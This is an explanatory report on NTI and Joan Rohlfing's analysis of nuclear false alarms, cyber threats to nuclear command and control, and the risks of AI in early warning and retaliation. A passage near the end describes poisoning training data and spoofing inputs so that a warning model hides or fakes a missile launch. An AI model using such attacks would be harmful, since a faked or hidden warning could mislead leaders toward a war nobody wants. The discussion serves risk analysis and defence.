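# Joan Rohlfing and NTI on cyber threats and AI in nuclear command and control

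## Who Joan Rohlfing and NTI are, and why they fear a nuclear blunder

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a Washington nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Media entrepreneur Ted Turner and former US senator Sam Nunn founded it in 2001. As its president from January 2010 until June 2025, Joan Rohlfing argued that nuclear deterrence, the threat to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating counterattack, depends on fallible people and machines, and that a mistake could start a nuclear war no leader wanted. Her own warnings are mostly about blunders and the vulnerability of digital systems to cyberattack. Others at NTI did the detailed work on artificial intelligence (AI).

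According to NTI's biography, Rohlfing began her career in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, later joined the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, and held two senior national security posts at the Department of Energy under President Clinton. In 1999 and 2000, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, she advised the US ambassador in New Delhi. She helped draw up NTI's mission before it opened and was a senior vice president there for nine years before becoming president. When NTI announced her departure, it said she was moving to a new company, founded with her son, that would use AI to reduce nuclear risk. She is now president of Triastron, which builds technology to prevent nuclear war. Christine Wormuth, Secretary of the Army from 2021 to 2025, became NTI's president and chief executive on November 17, 2025 (NTI, 2025). That same month, Shaw, Williams and colleagues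 (2025) thanked Rohlfing for her contributions to their NTI report, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. The statements below all date from her presidency.

### How a warning reaches the president

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president relies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and to order or withhold a launch. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, cite an estimate that American NC3 includes more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

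Early warning starts when infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile's plume and send the data to command centers almost at once. Ground radars then find and track the missile itself. Software compares the readings with preset thresholds, and officers judge whether the threat is real. They include officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack, and at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. If they believe the threat is real, they bring in the president, but American procedure first requires two physically different kinds of sensor, usually satellite and radar, to agree. Specialists call this rule dual phenomenology. A reflection or a software fault may fool one kind of sensor, but it is much less likely to fool both in the same way at the same time.

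A president has little time to confirm a warning of nuclear attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on false alarms, the satellites of the 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the older ground radars about 15. A president who waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning of intercontinental missiles therefore has about 15 minutes at most, and the officers' conferences and the transmission of any order use up part of that. Robert Gates, a White House aide in the 1970s and later defense secretary, put the president's own decision time at three to seven minutes. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time. In October 1979 the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a colonel on the White House staff, at four in the morning to report such a missile off Oregon. The alarm was false,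 but according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom had wondered what to do with his remaining four or five minutes.

Time pressure matters most for launch under attack, which means firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, so a president may feel pressed to launch them before they are destroyed. American planners added this option to the war plan in the late 1970s. Odom objected at the time in a memorandum that the National Security Archive has published. He argued that warning systems were not good enough to show that the silos were under attack, and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos anyway. Some of the time pressure is a policy choice, because a president can also wait and rely on submarines at sea, which would survive to retaliate.

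People who study such systems also distinguish them by the human's role. A human is "in the loop" when a person makes the final decision, "on the loop" when a person supervises a machine that acts, and "out of the loop" when no person is involved. American software sorts data and suggests options, and the president decides. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system of the 1980s gave people a smaller role. If contact with the leadership had ceased and atomic bombs had gone off, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos.

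### The argument from fallibility

Rohlfing made her case in October 2021 to a London audience of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. In *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing at Effective Altruism Global*, Rohlfing (2021) says that strategists around 1950 had no technical defense against nuclear weapons, so they settled for deterring attacks by making the consequences unacceptable. She argues that this works only if leaders are rational, their information is accurate, and thousands of weapons and the command system around them never fail.

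She thinks relying on any of this is unsafe. Nearly every nuclear-armed state gives one person the authority to launch, and in a February interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), a nonprofit that gives career advice, she said the stability of several recent leaders was open to question. Information may be incomplete or wrong, and a leader has only minutes to check it. The components are increasingly digital, which exposes them to cyberattack. Strategists designed the arrangement for two powers with slow bombers, but there are now nine nuclear-armed states, with missiles much faster than those bombers.

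In her London talk, Rohlfing names four ways the system could fail. Human error or a broken part could cause an accident. Terrorists could set off a weapon, which she thinks is unlikely to end civilization by itself but could trigger a larger exchange between states. An irrational leader could act rashly. Finally, leaders could miscalculate because of bad information, which she fears most.

Deterrence does nothing about most of these, because it is meant to dissuade an adversary from a deliberate attack. In *The Myth of "Just" Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Rohlfing adds that it makes some of them worse. A threat has to be credible, so states keep missiles ready to fire and rehearse launching them, which leaves less chance to catch an error. Deterrence also does not limit the damage when it fails. She proposes a legal ban on nuclear weapons, with monitoring strong enough to enforce it (she hopes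 AI will help there), and steps to make existing arsenals less dangerous in the meantime.

In the 2022 interview, Rohlfing called a blunder "much more likely" than deliberate use, which she considered a fairly low risk because it would not be rational for any leader. She was more cautious in the 2023 article, where she described mistakes, accidents, cyber exploits and false warnings as "equally likely pathways".

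This ranking is the weakest part of the argument. To rank deliberate use so low, she has to assume that leaders are rational, which she tells her audience not to count on. A long list of parts that can fail also doesn't show how often a failure would lead to a launch. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that deterrence, even where it works, gives no protection against a war that starts by mistake. She does think deterrence works for its intended purpose. When her interviewer raised an argument for a larger American arsenal, she answered that the existing deterrent was extremely robust.

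### High reliability and normal accidents

The people who run the arsenals accept that parts sometimes fail, but they assume that the system catches its own errors. Rohlfing has disagreed with friends and former colleagues in the Pentagon about this, and she explains the disagreement using the work of Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist. His book *The Limits of Safety* tested two theories of organizations against the history of nuclear weapons accidents.

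According to the "high reliability" theory, good design, redundancy and constant training can make an organization safe even when its parts are not. According to the "normal accidents" theory, complex systems produce combinations of small failures that no designer foresaw, so serious accidents are a normal product of the system, even if they are rare. Rohlfing favors the second theory because of what she saw in her years in the field and because the system has to work for so long. In her view, an organization may be very good and still not be good enough for centuries. She says senior people in the military and the civilian nuclear establishment are divided between the two theories.

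The best-known case is the false alarm of November 9, 1979, which Rohlfing and her interviewer both used as their example of a blunder. Screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a full-scale Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a pattern that operators could not mistake for a local glitch, with missiles heading for command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off, though the president was not on board.

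The attack was a simulation. According to the National Security Archive, software for testing NORAD's computers had crossed into the live warning display, and nobody could explain how. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account that is still repeated but that the Archive calls a distortion.

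In a declassified memorandum in *NORAD False Alarm* by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter what happened next. Within a minute, officers noticed that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had found no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working normally. In less than six minutes the officers judged the warning false. They never convened the higher conference that includes the president, and no nuclear-armed aircraft moved. Brown admitted to errors, but the episode reassured him that human judgment and separate channels of warning stop a mistake before it spreads.

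This is decent evidence for high reliability. The cross-check between sensors worked as designed, and quickly. But Brown also told Carter that a new rule on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of another such incident. Seven months later, on June 3 and June 6, 1980, NORAD's computers sent out false warnings. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip that had replaced zeros with 2s in routine messages, so the messages showed first 2 and then 200 missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Brown had fixed one fault and a different one had appeared, much as normal accident theory would lead one to expect. He now warned Carter to be ready for another false alert from some unrelated malfunction.

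Rohlfing recalled that the 1979 alarm had reached the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Gates gives the same account in his memoirs. He writes that Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then 2,200, and called a third time to cancel the warning a minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to June 3, 1980, so Rohlfing may be combining two alarms, though that wouldn't change her point.

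Officers who see an all-out attack on a screen are more likely to suspect an error in a calm week than in a crisis. Sagan argued that the alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a period of serious tension, and Rohlfing agreed when her interviewer said much the same on the day Russia invaded Ukraine. It was also lucky that the 1979 error was in the display and the sensors behind it were still giving correct readings. If a fault or an intruder had also affected the sensor data, officers could not have relied on it to recognize the false alarm.

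### Seventy quiet years and a half percent

Rohlfing reports that defenders of deterrence mainly give a simpler reply, which is that it has worked for more than 70 years. That record is some evidence, but how much depends on the level of risk one is trying to rule out. If the annual risk of catastrophe were a constant p, which is unrealistic but makes the arithmetic easy, the chance of 70 years without one would be (1 − p)^70, and the chance of at least one in the 79 years left in the century when she spoke would be 1 − (1 − p)^79.

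| Annual risk | Chance of 70 quiet years | Chance of a catastrophe within 79 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 97% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 70% | 33% |
| 1% | 49% | 55% |
| 3% | 12% | 91% |
| 4% | 6% | 96% |

So 70 years without nuclear war are good evidence against a constant annual risk of 4 percent or more. They barely help distinguish a 0.5 percent risk from one ten times smaller, because 70 years without nuclear war would be likely under either, yet the difference between the two risks is very large over a century. The record also can't show whether Rohlfing is right to rank blunder above attack, because neither has yet caused a nuclear war.

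In London, Rohlfing gave 0.5 percent a year as her own estimate of the risk of a "global catastrophic nuclear event", by which she means a large exchange with severe and lasting effects on the whole world. She concluded that there was a 40 percent chance of one by 2100. Adding 0.5 percent for each of 79 years gives a similar figure, 39.5 percent, but this overstates the risk because it counts futures with two or more catastrophes more than once. Compounding the annual risk gives about 33 percent, which only slightly weakens her case.

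The larger problem is that the half percent is Rohlfing's own judgment, which she called conservative, and is not based on a measurement. In the same talk she quoted the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, who describes the risk of deterrence failing as totally unknown. She also said, in answer to a question, that the annual risk in 2021 was at least as high as during the Cuban Missile Crisis. If so, either the risk in 1962 was no more than half a percent, which few people who worry about nuclear war would accept, or her figure is too low. Four months later, as Russian troops were entering Ukraine, she told 80,000 Hours that she would at least double the figure for the time being.

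Her colleagues were gloomier. Shortly before that interview, a core group of NTI staff had each written down the probability of a major nuclear event by the end of the century, without seeing the others' answers. Rohlfing's number was by far the lowest, and many of the others wrote 90 to 95 percent. If the risk is constant, those estimates imply a 3 to 4 percent chance each year, and the world would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of the 70 years it has had without such an event. Her colleagues' estimates are easier to reconcile with that history if they believe the danger is now much greater than it was for most of the Cold War and after. Rohlfing suggested this when she attributed their pessimism to growing complexity, new technology and great-power rivalry.

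## How cyberattacks could undermine nuclear weapons and warning systems

Rohlfing's greatest fear is that a leader will act on bad information, which a cyberattack could produce. She told 80,000 Hours that she considered a hack of American nuclear weapons "one of the most likely pathways to nuclear use".

Rohlfing argues that nuclear forces contain thousands of digital parts, some from factories with poor security, so a part may be faulty or compromised before anyone installs it. Disconnecting a system from the internet doesn't make it safe either. Iran's uranium centrifuges had no internet connection, and a cyberattack still made them fail on a large scale. She concludes that, because no technical fix can give full assurance, governments have to plan as if intruders may already be inside their systems and change their nuclear policies accordingly.

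### What the Defense Science Board found

Rohlfing bases her claim that there is no technical fix on *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, which gives the US defense secretary independent advice. The board's 24-member task force worked for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings. It concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack from an opponent that combined cyber tools with all its other military and intelligence capabilities.

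Part of the evidence came from the Pentagon's red teams, who play the attacker in exercises. Small teams using tools that anyone could download disrupted American forces so badly that organizers typically had to restart the exercise without the cyberattack.

The board sorted attackers into six tiers. Those in the lowest two exploit known weaknesses, and those in the middle two can discover new ones. Attackers at the top can spend billions of dollars and years creating weaknesses in systems that are otherwise well protected. The board placed only a few countries there, such as the United States, China and Russia, and judged that a complete defense against them was impossible.

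Rohlfing told her London audience that, according to this study, no comprehensive technical approach would protect American military systems, including nuclear ones. Her summary is fair but omits the board's view that the Pentagon could manage and contain the risk. The board cited nuclear deterrence in the Cold War as one example of a danger successfully contained, but Rohlfing regards deterrence as a reckless bet.

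In the interview, Rohlfing went further and said the study's upshot was that nuclear forces may already be compromised. The Defense Science Board made the narrower point that nobody had assessed most nuclear systems from end to end against a top-tier attack, and it wanted that done immediately. It also expected deterrence to remain viable for the foreseeable future, because the few states capable of such an attack had much to lose and the United States could work out who was responsible. Rohlfing's stronger wording is closer to that of a report NTI published five years after the Board's study.

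### NTI's study group and its four scenarios

NTI convened its Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Study Group in 2016, though Rohlfing dates it to 2018, the year of its report. The chairs were Sam Nunn, NTI vice chair Des Browne, and former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, who was then NTI's chief executive. The members included Rohlfing, Scott Sagan, former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, several cybersecurity specialists, and Eugene Habiger, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. Of the 33 people listed, 13 had an NTI title, so the group was only partly an outside check on NTI's concerns.

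The group met twice. In September 2016 members agreed that the threat was real and began to identify the systems at risk, and in June 2017 they worked through four scenarios. Two NTI staff members wrote the report, *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), and participants did not have to endorse all of it. The report calls the scenarios plausible and representative of the most significant threats but gives no probabilities.

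A cyberattack could create a false warning of a nuclear strike. In one scenario, tensions with Russia are as high as at any time since the Cold War, and NORAD's screens show many incoming missiles in the middle of the night. The president knows that someone may have faked the signals but has only minutes to find out, and waiting could mean losing a large part of the arsenal on the ground. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think the most likely culprit would be a third country or a nonstate group. A hostile state would have more reason to blind the warning system and hide a real attack.

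As evidence that this could happen, they cite the faulty chip of 1980 and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, when a warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five missiles. Both were accidents, and neither led to a launch. An intruder would also have to deceive both satellites and radar, or stop officers from checking the display against the sensors, as officers did in 1979.

**Lost communication.** In a hypothetical political crisis, Russian commanders receive a warning of American missiles that seems implausible. They know hackers have tried to enter their systems, so they try to reach their American counterparts, but the lines are down and they cannot find out that the warning is false. Cutting a president off from the nuclear forces could be just as dangerous, because leaders who fear they will soon be unable to order retaliation may order it too early.

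The attacker may not intend any of this. Some satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and militaries often attack communications early in a conventional war. The country attacked could mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike. The precedents are again mostly accidents. In 2010 a hardware failure cut contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for 45 minutes. In 2003 a computer worm shut down safety displays at an Ohio nuclear power station for five hours, though the Defense Science Board notes that the plant was idle.

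In one scenario, someone who has passed a contractor's background checks puts malicious code into a weapon component. If officials discover it during a crisis, they will not know how many other weapons contain it or whether an attack is about to follow. Code that doesn't work, or a credible false claim to have planted it, could have the same effect. Deterrence depends on both sides believing that the weapons will work. In the most extreme case, which Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider the least likely, an adversary might feel emboldened to strike, or American leaders might feel they had to use their weapons before losing them.

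In a theft scenario, the security systems at a base go down during unrest in a European country that hosts American nuclear weapons, and weeks later a weapon turns out to be missing. The precedent is the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, when Incirlik Air Base, where the United States stored nuclear weapons, lost power and the authorities detained its Turkish commander. Those events had nothing to do with hacking, but a cyberattack on locks and alarms would help a thief most during that kind of disorder.

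The scenario also covers unauthorized use by other means, including a forged launch order. The authors find this less credible than the other scenarios, although they think the risk may grow. They are more concerned that an attack could mislead leaders than that a hacker could fire a missile.

### More time to decide

Even if no defense is certain to hold, a government can try to make a successful attack less dangerous. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's first recommendation is therefore to give leaders more time to decide, possibly by taking some missiles off alert. They think this may be the only way to compensate for the cyber risk to early warning.

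The study group disagreed about a policy called "decide under attack" and left the question open. Under this policy, a president who received a warning could order retaliation to begin after a delay, for example ten hours, perhaps on condition that someone had confirmed the attack. Supporters said this would leave time to cancel the order if the warning was false, while still guaranteeing a response if it was real. Critics feared that a president would give a delayed order too readily, that cancelling it might fail, or that news of it would leak and provoke an attack. Some also objected to removing human control, since the president might be dead or incapacitated when the order took effect.

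Most of the other recommendations are ordinary good practice. The authors want critical systems to differ enough that one failure cannot disable several of them, and they favor keeping some nondigital equipment. They also call for better protection of the weapons themselves, especially those in Europe, and for a reserve of experts who understand both cyberattacks and nuclear systems.

They also propose an international norm against cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems, though they admit it would be hard to verify. They argue that if states had promised not to launch such attacks, the victim of one could more readily suspect a nonstate group and avoid escalating. That would help to prevent a mistaken war, but it would also make it easier for a state that broke its promise to escape blame.

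### A more digital arsenal

The United States is replacing most of its nuclear forces for the first time since the 1980s, and the new equipment is more digital than the old. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization* (Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2020) uses budget requests and other public documents to examine 46 programs in or related to this effort.

| Service or department | Programs | Adding or upgrading digital components | Adding automation or machine learning |
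|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 25 | 23 | 4 |
| Space Force | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Navy | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Department of Energy | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 41 | 11 |

Nearly half of the programs reviewed will serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which makes it easier to misread an attack on one as an attack on the other. The table leaves out many command and control systems because the budget documents do not list them as separate programs. It also counts digital parts without measuring the danger they pose, so an automatic switch for backup power counts as much as the software that will analyze warnings from satellites.

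Dumbacher and Stoutland cite more direct evidence that security has lagged, a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The review reported that testers had found serious weaknesses in weapons that the responsible officials believed were secure. Public documents describe no program-specific cybersecurity measures for at least four of the 46 nuclear programs. Supplier problems can also cause delays and raise costs without an attack. A problem with a commercial electrical part delayed the new B61-12 bomb by almost two years and added as much as $700 million to its cost.

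The paper does not oppose modernization, but it recommends that program managers give digital security and reliability the same weight as cost, schedule and performance, and that they test digital systems with methods suited to digital technology. It also recommends that officials account for the new vulnerabilities when they revise nuclear policy.

### Proposals for Washington and Moscow

The study group had recommended talks with Russia. Unofficial ones began in Moscow in 2019 and continued online in 2020 and 2021. NTI's partner, according to NTI's *U.S.-Russia Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Dialogue*, was the Institute for U.S. and Canadian Studies in Moscow. By the time the results appeared in NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), Russia had invaded Ukraine. There are six proposals for the two governments:

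- Stay out of each other's nuclear weapons, command and warning systems, even for spying.
- Look for ways to separate nuclear from conventional systems.
- Keep improving the cybersecurity of their own nuclear systems, partly through fail-safe reviews, which look for ways a weapon could be used by accident or without authority.
- Share more information and communicate faster when tensions rise.
- Require the same approval for a cyber operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent as for the use of a nuclear weapon.
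- Stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks.

The ban on spying is the most ambitious proposal. A government that discovers an intruder in its command system may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to collect information or to prepare sabotage. NTI argues that neither side would lose much intelligence by staying out, though intelligence agencies may well disagree. NTI also concedes that monitoring compliance might be impossible. The approval rule looks easier because either president could adopt it alone. In the United States, it would require the president's explicit consent before anyone could start such an operation.

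The last proposal has a major gap because NTI allows a possible exception for a cyberattack that severely affects nuclear command or warning systems. The exception would keep the nuclear threat in place when leaders are least sure what has happened and who did it. The Defense Science Board took a harder line in 2013. It wanted cyber and conventional options so that a president would not have to answer a catastrophic cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but it kept nuclear weapons as the ultimate response.

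The proposal on communication includes sharing data on missile launches, which has proved difficult. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up a joint center in Moscow, staffed by both countries around the clock, to reduce the chance of a launch based on a false warning. Disputes over taxes, liability and missile defense stalled the project, and another attempt in 2009 also failed. NTI now suggests an online center, which could start with public data and might include China.

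Governments have made more progress on measures they can take alone. Congress required a fail-safe review in its defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, after NTI had called for one publicly and privately, and the Biden administration announced the review in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In an earlier act, from December 2017, Congress had called for the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command and control every year. The mutual promises between Washington and Moscow were still proposals when NTI published them in September 2023.

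### How likely is a successful attack?

Outsiders cannot inspect classified systems, so any confident estimate of their vulnerability is suspect. NTI's *Developing Options to Address Cyber Threats to Nuclear Weapons* says that these threats are poorly understood because the systems are so sensitive. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the American command system "remains assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that this could at best describe a single moment, and they trust the Defense Science Board's assessment more. The board had access to insiders, but it finished gathering information in August 2012. By 2018 the Navy and Air Force were each spending about $500 million on improvements to strategic command and control, but outsiders cannot tell how much safer the money has made those systems.

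A weakness alone is also not enough for a successful attack. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer acknowledge that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system by 2018. The 1980 chip failed by accident, whereas a hacker would need access, knowledge of the system and a motive to produce the same result. Futter (2016), a British scholar who was a member of NTI's study group, points out in *Nuclear Weapons in the Cyber Age* that the most threatening attacks are usually aimed at particular machines and often require advance knowledge of them. He thinks cyber threats complicate the old problems of nuclear control without fundamentally transforming them.

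The false-warning scenario is also less likely than its vivid description makes it seem, because the people capable of carrying it out may not be the ones with a motive. The states in the board's top tier would have little to gain from convincing a rival that nuclear missiles were on the way. A terrorist group might want to start a war between other countries, but in 2013 it would have lacked the means.

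NTI's stronger argument is that a misread intrusion could lead to a nuclear war nobody wants. A state might enter a rival's command system to spy or to prepare for a possible later operation. If the rival finds the intruder during a crisis, it may conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces has begun. States already spy on each other's military networks, so causing this kind of mistake requires much less skill and malice than faking a missile attack. The Defense Science Board was confident that investigators could identify the source of a major cyberattack, since large operations leave clues and long ones allow time to trace them, but a president with only minutes to decide could not wait for that investigation.

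Old, isolated equipment may offer some protection. According to Dumbacher and Stoutland, the system that carries American launch orders used floppy disks until 2019 and had recently run on a 1970s IBM computer. Futter suggests that older, simpler systems may be safer from sabotage, because complex software tends to contain more flaws. Isolation is less dependable, since the attack on Iran's centrifuges reached isolated computers, and an infected flash drive compromised classified Pentagon networks in 2008.

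Old equipment cannot protect the arsenal forever, because it wears out and becomes harder to maintain. NTI's authors accept that most of it needs replacing, so the important question is how simple and isolated the new systems remain. A later Defense Science Board study advised against making new nuclear systems "networked by default", Federal News Network reported. Borghard, writing for the Atlantic Council, urged the Biden administration to identify where it should require analog or other resilient backups.

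### AI-enabled attacks

NTI's 2021 paper on AI in nuclear weapons systems reported that attackers were not yet successfully using AI to learn and improve. AI has since become far better at cyberattacks. Testers such as the UK government's AI Security Institute measure this progress partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks.

A simulated company network differs from a nuclear command and control system, where an attacker would face isolated and unusual equipment, live defenders and a largely secret design. An AI model's success against the simulated network would not show that it could cause a false missile warning.

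In the board's scheme, attackers needed money and expertise to discover new weaknesses. If an AI model can do some of that work cheaply, groups that have a motive but lack skill become more dangerous. Top-tier operations may still require spies, insiders and years of preparation, so AI would not necessarily put them within everyone's reach.

Contractors who design and build nuclear systems may be more immediately exposed, since their office networks are more like a simulated company network than a missile command post is. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2013 that the Pentagon and its contractors had already suffered "staggering losses" of design information.

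## What AI could do inside nuclear command and control

NTI published its main study of AI inside nuclear forces, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), in August 2021. Its lead author, Jill Hruby, had run Sandia National Laboratories after a long career there in nuclear weapons and related fields. She left NTI in July, before the study was published, to become the Department of Energy's under secretary for nuclear security. Her co-author, M. Nina Miller, had been an NTI intern. The judgments in the study are Hruby and Miller's, though they thank Rohlfing for encouraging the work from its early days.

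They expect nuclear-armed states to adopt AI wherever the benefits seem greater than the risks. They therefore ask how each possible use would affect strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear state has a strong reason to strike first or to build more weapons. Most of these uses were hypothetical when they wrote. They are fairly comfortable with AI that keeps communications working, but they think states should avoid AI that launches a retaliatory strike.

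### Why the software is hard to trust

Some of this software would be rule-based and follow if-then instructions people have written, as an aircraft autopilot does. The rest would use machine learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data and gives answers that are only probable. Either kind can fail suddenly in a situation its designers did not prepare it for.

Nobody has data on a real nuclear attack of the kind these systems would have to recognize. Engineers can record missile tests, but they have little data on hypersonic missiles, which maneuver at very high speed, or on failures of early warning systems. They would have to fill the gaps with simulations, which contain only what somebody thought to include. A designer could easily have left out the fault of 1979, when test software reached NORAD's live display. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American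 Security, concluded at the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *PONI Live Debate* (2025) that a system could look reliable through years of peace, earn its users' trust, and then fail in the first real crisis.

An enemy can also cause errors. It can poison the training data so that a system learns a mistake, which may stay hidden until it matters. Spoofing alters the input instead, for example by changing an image so slightly that a person doesn't notice but the software misclassifies it. Hruby and Miller warn that an intruder could use such methods to hide a missile launch or to fake one.

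Machine-learning results are also hard to explain. Engineers can read the numbers inside a neural network, but they often cannot tell why training produced them, so an officer with a few minutes to judge a warning could not check the reasoning behind it. This point from the 2021 paper still holds. Scharre said in 2025 that a real ability to see why a model gives an answer would change his view of the whole subject, but that such an ability was still a long way off.

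The last weakness is that data can carry its makers' assumptions. Amazon's experimental hiring software rejected women because most of the company's earlier hires were men. Similarly, a model of a rival state could contain its builders' mistaken beliefs about that state, and leaders might take those beliefs for an independent finding.

### Communication and early warning

AI could watch the communication networks for intruders and reroute messages around damaged links. Of the uses they compare, Hruby and Miller rate this one highest in benefit and lowest in risk. It is also probably stabilizing, because leaders who trust their communications have less reason to hurry, and an enemy has less hope of disabling those communications by hacking. But the AI would itself be a new target for hackers, and if only one side had it, the other might feel less secure. Hruby and Miller advise trying it first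 in less dangerous military networks.

In early warning, AI could combine satellite and radar data with other intelligence, compare a launch's heat signature with those of earlier launches, and estimate the target sooner. That could give leaders a little more time to decide. Hruby and Miller think using AI this way with today's satellites and radars would probably be stabilizing if designers can control the risk of error. They add that faster warning is not necessarily the best way to gain time.

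Some of the methods they describe would save time by weakening the cross-check between two physically different sensors. For instance, if satellites had already detected launch preparations at a site, the system might send an alert before radar confirmed the launch. For hypersonic missiles, it might compare two types of space-based sensor instead of using ground radar.

An example with invented numbers shows what the cross-check is worth. Suppose that a real attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any day and that the sensors always detect it. Suppose also that one sensor gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. False alarms are then ten times as common as attacks, so an alarm from that sensor is real only about 9 percent of the time. When a second sensor must agree, the chance that an alarm is real is

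a / (a + f × r)

where a is the daily chance of an attack, f is the daily chance of a false alarm from the first sensor, and r is the chance that the second sensor repeats the error.

| How often the second sensor repeats a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No second sensor | 9% | 27 years |
| 1 time in 10,000 (independent) | 99.9% | 270,000 years |
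| 1 time in 100 | 91% | 2,700 years |
| 1 time in 10 | 50% | 270 years |
| Always | 9% | 27 years |

A second sensor that shares one in ten of the first sensor's errors still helps, but it leaves leaders with about even odds that an alarm is real, whereas an independent sensor would leave them nearly certain. Software that combines both data streams can introduce shared errors even if the sensors are independent. A single program might misread the same unusual event in both streams, or it might use the satellite alarm to interpret a faint radar signal. It is safer to analyze the streams separately and let officers see both results before any program combines them.

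AI could also improve the odds that an alarm is real by spotting faulty sensors. If it cut the first sensor's false alarms by 90 percent, an alarm would be real 91 percent of the time, even if the sensors shared one error in ten.

### When better warning looks like a threat

Hruby and Miller are more worried about AI that works with large new networks of sensors. The United States would see a network that tracks hypersonic missiles as a source of earlier warning. Russia says it built its hypersonic missiles to get past American missile defenses, so it would probably see the network as a step toward shooting them down.

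Using AI to find mobile missile launchers could be worse for stability. China and North Korea depend on hiding their launchers so that some would survive a first strike. If AI made hiding them harder, both countries might build more missiles or plan to launch as soon as they were warned of an attack.

More accurate software makes this problem worse because it makes the other side feel more vulnerable. At the CSIS debate, Scharre argued against relying more on AI in nuclear decisions but called tracking mobile launchers a sensible application, since a machine can learn what a launcher looks like. He was right about the technical task, but Hruby and Miller's analysis suggests that reliability alone doesn't justify using AI this way.

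### Decision support

Decision support means helping leaders understand a situation and compare responses. Software could sift drone video and intelligence reports, and a well-trained system might simulate a conflict by playing against itself to estimate the next several moves. Hruby and Miller give the hopeful example of a system that detects that no massive attack is under way and that panic is spreading on social media.

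The main risk is that a mistake could spread from one system to another. The Pentagon is building a network for its conventional forces called JADC2, which is widely expected to use AI. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that JADC2 would exchange information with nuclear command and control. A wrong conclusion about a conventional battle could therefore reach people deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

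Hruby and Miller are inconsistent about decision support. In their executive summary, they group it with communication as relatively low-risk and probably stabilizing. In the comparison near the end, they describe only communication that way, and they advise close attention to the risks of decision support and early warning. The more cautious view is easier to defend. They also recommend that any decision-support system always offer leaders a non-nuclear response.

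### Automated retaliation and autonomous weapons

Hruby and Miller know of only one automated system for nuclear retaliation, the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which entered service in 1986 and left the final step to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet planners feared losing contact with the leaders who could order a counterstrike. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had switched Perimeter on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, then tested whether its link to the leadership still worked.

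Russia reportedly keeps Perimeter as a backup, and unconfirmed press reports say it now uses some AI. Anthony Barrett, a risk researcher whom Hruby and Miller cite, pointed out that Perimeter's sensors might mistake a meteorite strike for an American attack, or that terrorists might cut the communication lines. The officers in the bunker would then be the last protection against a mistaken launch.

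States might want to automate retaliation because an attack could kill the leader, destroy the missiles on the ground, or come too fast for people to respond. Two American military educators, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have made the argument about speed and want the United States to build an AI system with responses decided in advance. Hruby and Miller reply that it is hard to see why a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed, since the weapons exist mainly to deter. Guaranteed retaliation might discourage an attack, but a single error could start a nuclear war, and they conclude that states should avoid such systems. There are also less dangerous ways to address the risk of losing the leader or the missiles, such as relying on submarines.

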